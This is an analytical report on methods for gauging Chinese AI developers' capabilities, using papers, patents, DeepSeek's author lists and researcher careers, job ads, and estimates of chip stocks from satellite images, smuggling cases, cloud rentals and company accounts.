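Counting papers on a topic by keyword has the same problems as any Chinese keyword search. CSET's Map of Science, published by its Emerging Technology Observatory, uses citations instead. Software finds groups of papers that cite one another much more than they cite papers outside the group, and treats each group as a research cluster. Another program labels the clusters with typical terms, and users can see how fast each one is growing and which countries and organisations contribute most.

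Grouping papers by shared citations can bring together papers that use different words for the same idea, because they tend to cite the same earlier work. The method is weaker for Chinese-language journals, whose citations international databases often miss. This matters most for the security forces' research, since nearly all of it is in Chinese. A country's share of one cluster can also mislead, because some clusters contain only a few dozen papers.

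Analysts then have to match papers to people and organisations. "Wei Zhang" could be any of thousands of researchers, and the Latin spelling hides differences visible in Chinese characters. Email addresses, co-authors and subjects help to distinguish researchers who share a name. Organisations also appear under several names, and a student interning at a company may list both the company and a university.

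Analysts can count joint papers fully or fractionally. If a paper has two authors at Tsinghua and one at Alibaba, full counting gives each organisation one paper, while fractional counting gives Tsinghua two-thirds and Alibaba one-third. Full counting favours organisations with many partners, so the two methods can produce different rankings from the same papers.

Raw citation totals favour older papers and larger fields. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year is fairer, as is checking whether the paper ranks in the top 1% of that group. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that China produced 23.2% of AI publications in 2023 and received 22.6% of citations, so the average Chinese paper was cited about as often as the average paper worldwide. China led in volume, but American institutions still produced more of the 100 most-cited papers.

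### What papers can show

Papers are good evidence of what a country's researchers know and which problems interest them. Jin and colleagues found that after the US chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and on adapting and running them efficiently. This fits the idea that scarce chips pushed researchers towards efficiency. But the finding is an association, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave researchers everywhere a new reason to make language models cheaper.

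The finding was relevant to DeepSeek, which became famous for efficient models. But analysts couldn't have used it to distinguish DeepSeek from other Chinese developers, because many teams published on efficiency. Papers also usually report small-scale tests, while a frontier model depends on data, chips and engineering that its developer may never describe.

Papers contain even less information about a model before its release. A company can wait until launch day to publish a technical report, and it has the most reason to withhold methods that give it an advantage. If a productive team stops publishing, it may be working on something important, or its members may have left.

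Announcements of large models can also mislead analysts. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues chose the organisations for their survey of advanced Chinese AI partly by published research. They began with Baidu, which had announced a language model with 260 billion parameters, and Alibaba, which had announced one with 10 trillion. Alibaba became a leading developer, but with much smaller models, such as Qwen 3.8.

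### Do the rankings match the later leaders?

In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek became famous, UN News' *China-based inventors lead on global GenAI patents* (2024) reported WIPO's list of the ten largest generative AI patent applicants for 2014 to 2023, six of which were Chinese. The table adds the patent families published since then and State Grid, the state electricity company, which has risen quickly.

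| Organisation | Families published 2014–2023 | Families published 2024–2025 | Among today's leading model developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2,074 | 628 | Has its own models, but not among the leaders |
| Ping An | 1,564 | 676 | No |
| Baidu | 1,234 | 668 | Has its own models, but not among the leaders |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 607 | 789 | No |
| Alibaba | 571 | 234 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 418 | 371 | Yes |
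| State Grid | 291 | 853 | No |

(Alibaba's second figure comes from subtraction.)

Assuming the leading developers today are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance, only two of them were on the 2024 list, and those two ranked last among its Chinese entries. Counting Tencent as a leader would improve the result slightly. The test makes patents look slightly less useful than they are, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023 and the publication delay would have hidden nearly all their early applications.

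But the newer ranking, which runs to the end of 2025, is no better. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) again lists six Chinese organisations in the top ten, but Alibaba and ByteDance dropped to 11th and 12th. None of the other four leading developers made the top 25, in which Sony ranked last with 349 patent families. State Grid published more than three times as many families as Alibaba in 2024 and 2025, mostly because a huge utility has many uses for AI.

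Rankings by number of papers match the leading companies even less well, because universities dominate them. Stanford's 2023 AI Index put the Chinese Academy of Sciences first for AI papers in 2021, followed by Tsinghua and three other Chinese universities. But Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, so a university's high rank may be a useful clue to where new companies will find their founders and staff.

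## Records of researchers and their careers

A technical report's author list is also a partial staff list. DeepSeek names hundreds of people in the report for each major model, so outsiders can look up where its researchers trained and notice when they leave.

### From a name to a career

The analyst first copies the names from every version of a paper's author list, because the versions can differ. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) identifies nine people who were credited on DeepSeek's R1 paper either in the PDF or on the web page that hosts it, but not both. Five were only on the web page. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), published a month before the R1 paper, marks all five as former staff, so DeepSeek probably reused an old list for the web page.

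The next step is to find each name in Chinese characters. Two researchers called Shunyu Yao, for example, both studied at Tsinghua and later worked at leading American laboratories. In 2025, 姚顺雨 left OpenAI for Tencent, while 姚顺宇 left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. Their names differ only in the last character, so an analyst doing a careless search in English would mistake them for one person.

University pages and theses often give the Chinese characters of a researcher's name. An ORCID, a number that researchers register to identify their own work, is more reliable, but many engineers don't have one. Without one, the analyst should look for at least two independent links between a profile and the person, such as a shared co-author and the same laboratory.

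The affiliations on dated papers show where someone worked and when, and personal pages may list their degrees. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study* compiled such records by hand for R1's core contributors, using GitHub, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. It traced both of Daya Guo's degrees to Sun Yat-sen University, but found no education record for Dejian Yang. Professional networks provide little information about people in China, where LinkedIn closed its last local service in 2023.

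### Comparing successive lists

DeepSeek's contributor lists are unusually useful because they put an asterisk beside people who have left. The table compares *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model released in April, with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September.

| | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering names | 270 | 465 |
| Of these, marked as departed | 10 | 9 |
| Business and compliance names | 48 | 126 |

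None of the ten people marked in V4 appears in the later list. Of the other 260 researchers and engineers, 241 are still in the same group, though seven of them now have an asterisk. Six have moved to business and compliance, and 13 are missing. Five of the 13 may only have changed how they write their names ("J.Q. Zhu" could be the later list's "Jiaqi Zhu"), but the other eight have no obvious match.

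Between seven and 15 of the 260, or roughly 3% to 6%, therefore seem to have left. The upper figure may be too high, because some of the eight may have stayed but worked on a different model.

About 220 of the research and engineering names are new, which suggests rapid hiring. But DeepSeek has also changed whom it credits. Its first paper named 53 supporting staff without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) listed data annotators in a separate group, which V4 dropped. At least two people from that group, Meng Li and Tianyu Sun, are listed under business and compliance in V4.1-Flash. Some of the increase from 48 to 126 names under that heading may therefore be staff who already worked at DeepSeek.

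Yiyang Ma's name has an asterisk, marking a departure, in DeepSeek's V3 report but appears without one in the V4 and V4.1-Flash reports, so either he came back or the company hired someone with the same name.

The lists date departures only roughly. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, has no asterisk in the V3.2 report of December 2025 but has one in V4, so he left between the two. The lists also don't show where researchers went. Fuli Luo already had an asterisk in December 2024, but she didn't appear publicly at the phone maker Xiaomi, where she led the MiMo models, until about a year later. An analyst who noticed the asterisk would have known that DeepSeek had lost an experienced researcher, but not that Xiaomi was about to become a serious competitor.

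### The study of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston's study is the most detailed public attempt to trace the careers behind these names. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, from the one on the company's first language model in January 2024 to the one on R1 in January 2025. They found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201.

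The Hoover Institution published an update by the same authors in June 2026, which added the V3.2 and V4 papers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 197 of the 201 researchers had worked or studied at a Chinese institution, and 171 were at one when the data was collected. Of the 49 with US experience, 31 had spent only a year in the US.

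Early accounts described DeepSeek's team as young. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, wrote that the company hired new or recent graduates and doctoral students. Zegart and Johnston used citation data to argue that the researchers were more experienced than this suggests. The typical DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median for authors listed on OpenAI's o1 system card was 6.

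This evidence is mixed, because the median OpenAI author had 338 citations, while the median DeepSeek author had 249. The 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501, but it isn't fair to compare DeepSeek's most consistent contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list.

The rise in citations since then is weak evidence of experience. A widely cited paper raises the citation total of everyone credited on it, so much of the increase probably reflects the fame of R1 and V3. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that DeepSeek's own 2025 output accounts for part of the increase.

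The update also lacks affiliations for 85 authors (24%), compared with 10% in the first study. It reports that the group appearing on every paper still has 31 members, which is impossible under the original rule. Nobody can join a group whose members must have signed all the earlier papers, and Fuli Luo, one of the original 31, isn't credited on V4. The other 30 are, and 27 of the 31 were still on DeepSeek's list in September 2026.

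### Careers that may belong to someone else

Some careers in the 2025 study seem to combine the records of several people. Its list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, which are unlikely employers for language-model engineers. It also includes ORCID and Creative Commons, a licensing organisation. Both names often appear in the small print of papers, so software could have mistaken them for employers.

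The study also gives Peiyi Wang and Ruiqi Ge as examples of researchers who moved to the United States and stayed, yet DeepSeek's own list in V4.1-Flash includes both without an asterisk. It places Daya Guo at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York and Microsoft Research in Britain, whereas College Towns found that he did a joint doctorate with Microsoft Research Asia, which is based in Beijing. It credits Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long worked. It also says Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moved back and forth between China and America, although the usual accounts say he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran investment firms in China.

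A false foreign affiliation removes someone from the group with only Chinese experience, so the group's true share may be higher than 55%. Merging a young engineer's record with a senior American scientist's adds a US affiliation and thousands of citations, which could explain part of the study's finding that researchers with US experience had the strongest records.

The opposite error also occurs, because OpenAlex records where people worked when they published and so misses a foreign degree that produced no papers. Checking 50 careers by hand could have provided an estimate of both errors, but the 2025 study reports no such check.

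The broad conclusion, that DeepSeek relied mainly on people trained in China, is still likely to be right. But the study examined no other Chinese developer, so it can't establish whether this explains DeepSeek's success. If Moonshot and Zhipu had similar staff, DeepSeek's staff can't explain why it did better. The study appeared in April 2025, three months after R1. Four of the five papers were public before R1, so an analyst could have done most of the work in time for it to be an early sign, but would have needed to compare DeepSeek's staff with other developers' to know what it meant.

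### Who stays in the United States

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that researchers who train in the United States "are not retained". Their data can't support this as a general claim, because they looked only at people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. This sample excludes researchers who trained in the United States and stayed to work at a company such as Google.

A better approach is to start with researchers in the United States and see where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* for 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere. Given the sample size, the true share who stayed is plausibly between about 79% and 92%.

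A few returnees can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who went home and founded Moonshot.

The 100 names came from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of the now-closed think tank MacroPolo. The original tracker sampled 675 authors of papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of each author's undergraduate degree as a rough substitute for nationality. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated this for the 2022 conference, which accepted about a quarter of submissions. It treats authors of accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.

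Researchers with first degrees from China made up 29% of the sample in 2019 and nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the US share fell from 59% to 42%.

According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in the 2019 data. Multiplying each figure by that year's US share of the whole sample shows that Chinese graduates at US institutions made up about 16% of the sample in both years. Almost all of China's gain came from people working outside the US, mostly in China.

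The latest figures come from The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, which applied the same method to a sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Half of the researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Most of that increase had happened by 2022.

Anyone looking for the tracker online may find a misleading version. MacroPolo said in its closing notice that it would publish no new work on its site. Yet a page on the same domain, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, is labeled "Version 3.0" and names no authors. It puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China at 11%, down from 16% in 2019, but the original data put the 2019 figure at 37%. The 11% may be a misreading of the original tracker, in which 11% of researchers from all countries worked in China.

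Conference authors are also an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier models, because many engineers who run large training jobs or design data centres never submit a paper. Author lists in technical reports include more of these engineers, but they can also include managers who did little of the research.

### Job advertisements

A job advertisement can reveal what a company wants to do next, whereas published work shows what its staff have already done. Useful details include the team, the city, the number of openings and any hardware or software named. For instance, a developer that starts advertising for engineers with experience of Huawei's chips may be preparing to move some of its work onto those chips.

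In July 2022, ByteDance was advertising for chip engineers and told CNBC that it was exploring designing its own chips. The advertisements were a good sign of its intentions but a poor guide to timing, since news reports still described its AI chips as under development two years later.

A single job advertisement is weak evidence, because recruiters repost old vacancies and companies sometimes advertise mainly to see who applies. Analysts should remove duplicates and compare the number of posts with the company's usual level. An unfilled vacancy may even be a sign of weakness, since the company still lacks the skill it is advertising for. Large collections, such as the 6.8 million postings that CSET classified, are better for studying the whole labour market than for studying one developer's plans.

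### Travel limits

In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports. Neither report shows how many people the limits affected or whether they still apply.

Limits on travel make some signs harder to interpret. Hannas and colleagues list the disappearance of well-known researchers from public view as a warning sign, but a researcher who stops attending foreign conferences may be unable to travel. Similarly, if few researchers leave a Chinese company, it could be because they are loyal, are paid well or don't have their passports.

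American policy has also affected researchers' movement. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays from 2018 onwards, and cases in which US customs officers searched Chinese researchers' electronic devices.

### Privacy and ethnic profiling

Most people in these datasets never chose to be the subject of an intelligence study, and some DeepSeek staff seem to want less exposure. V4.1-Flash shortens 16 of its research and engineering names to initials or a partial surname, and "Y.W. Ma" in V4 is now "Y.W. M.". An analyst could probably identify some of these people from earlier papers, but that would defeat the purpose of the abbreviation and add almost nothing to a count of staff.

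The risk of ethnic profiling is greatest for researchers in the United States. Several prosecutions of Chinese scientists there failed after further investigation, and in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. If a dataset wrongly links someone to a Chinese company, that person could lose a visa or a job.

Surnames are a poor way to identify Chinese researchers because they also pick out Singaporeans, Taiwanese and Americans whose families left China generations ago. MacroPolo (2019) used Chinese surnames to select authors for an early study of the NeurIPS 2018 conference, before looking at where they had studied. The later trackers' use of undergraduate degrees is better because it measures something a person did. But a degree doesn't establish nationality, let alone loyalty to a government, and this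 method counts a Chinese citizen who went to an American university at 18 as American.

Researchers have mostly responded by limiting what they collect and publish. College Towns used only public professional profiles. Sheehan and Zhuang reported totals for their 100 researchers and named only Yang, who was already a public figure. Zegart and Johnston published many individual career histories, some of which appear to be wrong. Publishing names lets readers find these mistakes, but Zegart and Johnston could have shared the full list only with researchers who wanted to check it.

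Privacy law also limits the use of researchers' records. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows "reasonable" use of information already public, but requires consent if the use would have a major effect on the person. By its own terms, the law also applies to foreigners who analyse the behaviour of people in China. European groups such as MERICS must also follow EU data protection rules.

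## Estimating a developer's computing power

A developer's chips limit which models it can train. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and that the number could reach millions by 2030. Chips are also easier to count than talent because they fill large buildings, cross borders and are expensive. Analysts therefore use computing power more than any other input to predict what a developer will be able to do.

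However, a chip count is a better guide to what a developer can attempt than to how good the result will be. Авдеев (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Yet the institute puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind, and attributes part of their success to distillation.

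Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak computing performance. The unit ignores memory and software. By this measure, Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions, which depends more on memory.

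### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts identify the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, then use the specifications of hundreds of similar products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units and allow for heat from lights and power supplies to get the IT power, the electricity available to the servers. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.

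Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined images of its three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone had far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so they concluded it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Elsewhere on the campus, four apparently complete buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

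A completed building may still be empty, but water vapour above a cooling tower suggests that it is running. So do coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment while the blades keep moving. Three of the four buildings had shown such signs by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth will open in late December, about three months after the local government announced that the building had passed its completion checks.

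Cottier and Bye guessed which chips were in each building based on what Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. Their guess was mostly Ascend 910Cs, with some older 910Bs in the first building. The table reconstructs the rest of the calculation.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power the cooling could support | Four buildings | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | 286 × 0.76 | About 217 MW |
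| Leave out the unopened building | 217 − 46 | About 170 MW |
| Convert power to chips | 170 MW ÷ 1,500 watts | About 113,000 chips |
| Convert the 910Cs | 105,000 × 0.76 | 79,800 H100-equivalents |
| Convert the 910Bs | 8,000 × 0.34 | 2,700 H100-equivalents |

(The two 0.76s are unrelated. The first is the share of racks in use and the second is the 910C's performance relative to an H100.)

The total is about 82,500, close to the 81,000 that Epoch published. The 1,500 watts per chip comes from dividing Epoch's power figure by its chip count, so it needs a separate check. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 of Huawei's 384-chip systems would use about 23 MW, or roughly 1,430 watts per chip, which is close to the 1,500-watt figure.

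Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Much of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model, because the same equipment can remove from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but Epoch had adjusted the model using those same values, so its errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors, as when Epoch calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

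The allowance for empty racks is also weak, because the 76% is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, which is larger than Huawei's campus. If Huawei's racks were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion also overstates the 910C's usefulness for training. Many developers train in an 8-bit format called FP8. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so its rating must come from 8-bit integer arithmetic, which is more useful for running a finished model than for training one.

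Even with these uncertainties, Horinger has far less computing capacity than the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, with a range of 3% to 12% if the Colossus estimate is treated as exact. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch's data centre database may be missing some large Chinese sites, because it covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity and consists mostly of American sites.

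Satellite images are particularly useful for forecasting, because the buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from a shell to full operation. In August 2026 only one new building was under construction there. Epoch expects it to open in early 2028 and raise the site's capacity to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger but probably serves a range of customers, and the images don't show who they are.

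### Counting chips as they move

Analysts can also add up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained from every source, as ChinaTalk did in spring 2026.

| How China gets the computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
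| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that publish their sales. Analysts can check domestic production by counting components. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It calculated the second figure from the number of chips that each available supply of memory could support, including old stockpiles and smuggled parts. Those 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship that year.

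The day after publishing the supply estimate, ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which based its estimate on how much computing the country's AI services and training runs would need. That estimate also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the second estimate, as its author acknowledged, relied on even more guesswork than the first.

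An official Chinese figure provides another rough check on ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. A government speech, linked in a reader's comment on the first article, put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual Chinese convention, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

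These totals go out of date quickly. By October 2026 the Institute for Progress put China's access to computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027. Some of the increase since spring must be real growth, but the two groups used different methods, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure how much China added.

Customs records can reveal trade that one country fails to report. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of such a gap can arise innocently. For instance, an importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporter may record only their first stop, such as Hong Kong.

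### Estimating smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 chips.

The study combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists believe left legal supply chains, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be wrong and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each is likely to sell.

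A simplified version of the first method shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 141,000, reached China. If investigators had detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be about 564,000. It would be about 1.4 million if they had detected 10%, and about 176,000 if they had detected 80%. Epoch chose a median detection rate of about 25%, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

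The evidence also depends heavily on two cases, which account for about 89% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found servers containing only about 86,000 of them. The remaining GPUs, roughly 50,000, are unaccounted for, but that doesn't prove they went to China.

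ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is well within Epoch's interval. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates build on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### How few chips appear in public records

C4ADS, a non-profit that traces sanctions evasion, searched documents for restricted chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS also used trade records to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

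Epoch estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, or 140,000 in an average six months. The 56 chips in C4ADS's six-month sample would be about one in 2,500 of those. Even if Epoch's estimate were ten times too high, the sample would include only one chip in 250. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and the companies likely to want the most chips don't have to publish tenders. Finding few restricted chips in tenders therefore doesn't show that few reached China.

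Two reports in November 2026 described further purchases. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) cited a June award notice from the centre, which has been on the US Entity List since 2021. The centre ordered "one batch" of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers for 148,500 yuan, about $22,000. At their US launch prices of roughly $2,000 and $4,000, that would buy at most about ten items. The notice doesn't specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a US licence for sale to China, or a version made for the Chinese market. However, even products on general sale in China can be off limits to a company or institution on the Entity List.

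The second purchase involved a much more powerful chip, the H200. ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reported that a university with close PLA ties had bought H200s in October. Since January, the US government has considered applications to export H200s to China under certain conditions, so their presence there doesn't necessarily indicate a violation. The buyer's inclusion on an export blacklist is stronger evidence of one. Like the PLA's requests for chips, the two purchases show that blacklisted institutions still seek Nvidia products and sometimes find suppliers, but they reveal little about the total quantity.

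### What company accounts can add

Company accounts link spending to a particular developer, which satellite images and national totals can't do. This method works better for Zhipu and MiniMax than for DeepSeek because both are listed in Hong Kong. A company that lists there must publish a prospectus with several years of audited accounts, then annual and half-yearly reports.

Companies usually record rented computing power as an expense straight away. The cost of training normally falls under research and development, while the cost of serving customers falls under cost of sales. This split is useful because few other public sources separate training from serving customers. When a company buys chips, it records them as an asset and spreads their cost over several years. A developer that switches from renting to buying can therefore report lower expenses while gaining more chips.

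An analyst needs a price to convert spending into a number of chips. Suppose a developer spends 1 billion yuan (about $148 million) in half a year on rented computing power for research. This invented amount is slightly more than Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026.

| Price per H100-equivalent per hour | Chip-hours bought | Chips running for the whole half-year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 148 million | About 34,000 |
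| $2 | 74 million | About 17,000 |
| $3 | 49 million | About 11,000 |

DeepSeek assumed the $2 rate for an Nvidia H800 in its V3 report, and the $1 rate allows for a large discount. The $3 rate is based on Horinger, which Epoch estimates cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Spreading that over three years gives $3 an hour before electricity and profit.

The assumed price alone changes the estimate threefold. The analyst should also check whether the spending includes storage, networking or computing for customers, and whether the developer paid for chips that sat idle. Revenue can't replace the spending figure, because developers often spend investors' money as well.

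### From a national total to one developer

Estimating one developer's share of a national total is the hardest step. If China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents were divided equally among 15 serious developers, each would have about 187,000. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that his company had about 20,000. Equal division would overestimate DeepSeek's computing power roughly ninefold. Many of China's chips belong to cloud companies, state bodies and businesses that don't train frontier models.

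Renting chips abroad makes a developer's computing power even harder to estimate, because the chips never enter China and the customer's name is often secret. These rentals are generally legal under current US rules if the customer isn't on a sanctions list and the use isn't restricted. By May 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a revised bill to control them, the Remote Access Security Act, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

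Estimates of this rented capacity vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* examines how much capacity would remain after American AI companies had rented theirs. It gives an upper limit of about 9 million H100-equivalents and a lower limit of 670,000. According to the paper, the lower figure is more likely if press reports are accurate. The Institute for Progress estimates about 1 million in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

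These chips are also unevenly distributed among developers. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Crediting DeepSeek or Zhipu with a proportional share would therefore be a mistake. Analysts must also avoid counting chips twice. For example, Megaspeed's GPUs in Malaysia could belong in the rental total and its missing ones in the smuggling total.

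Distance from China does not seem to make foreign data centres unsuitable for large training runs. During training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same cluster, so a slow connection to China matters little. ChinaTalk suggests otherwise, but a reader disputed this in a comment. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

Finally, the analyst has to separate the computing power used for training from that used to serve customers. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's models processed 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day for paying customers in mid-2026. He also estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips, the number Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated, could process 11 trillion to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran its smaller V4 model. Paying customers could therefore occupy between about a fifth and nine-tenths of those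 chips, not counting use of the free chatbot.

Only some of the chips left for research go to the final training run. Cunningham suggests that this run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, because the developer also has to test designs and train smaller versions. An analyst who counts only the final run can therefore greatly underestimate how many chips the developer needs.

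### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Analysts have argued about DeepSeek's chips since its models became famous. The table converts the main claims into H100-equivalents, using ChinaTalk's conversion rates for the older chips.

| Source of the claim | Date | Claimed chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 暗涌Waves | May 2023 | About 10,000 A100s | About 3,200 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Before R1's success | More than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs | At least 7,500; 50,000 or more if all H100s or H800s |
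| Geopolitechs | Early 2025 | About 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s | About 6,200 |
| Leaked transcript | May 2026 | About 20,000 "H-equivalents" | About 20,000 |

The earliest claim has the clearest basis. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) described a supercomputer, Firefly II, that cost DeepSeek's parent company 1 billion yuan. That is 100,000 yuan for each of its 10,000 A100s, a plausible price for the chips and the equipment around them.

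The claim of 50,000 Hopper chips is harder to interpret because that generation of Nvidia chips includes the powerful H100 and H800 but also the much weaker H20. Fifty thousand H20s would have only about as much computing power as 7,500 H100s. The chief executive of Scale AI, an American data company, also claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 GPUs. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* rejected that figure as too high and maintained that DeepSeek had bought no chips in breach of the rules. But its count relied on public information, which would be unlikely to include secret purchases.

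The newest evidence is a transcript, leaked in July 2026, of a meeting between Liang and potential investors. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) contains extracts in which Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents" and says that most had arrived in the previous month or two.

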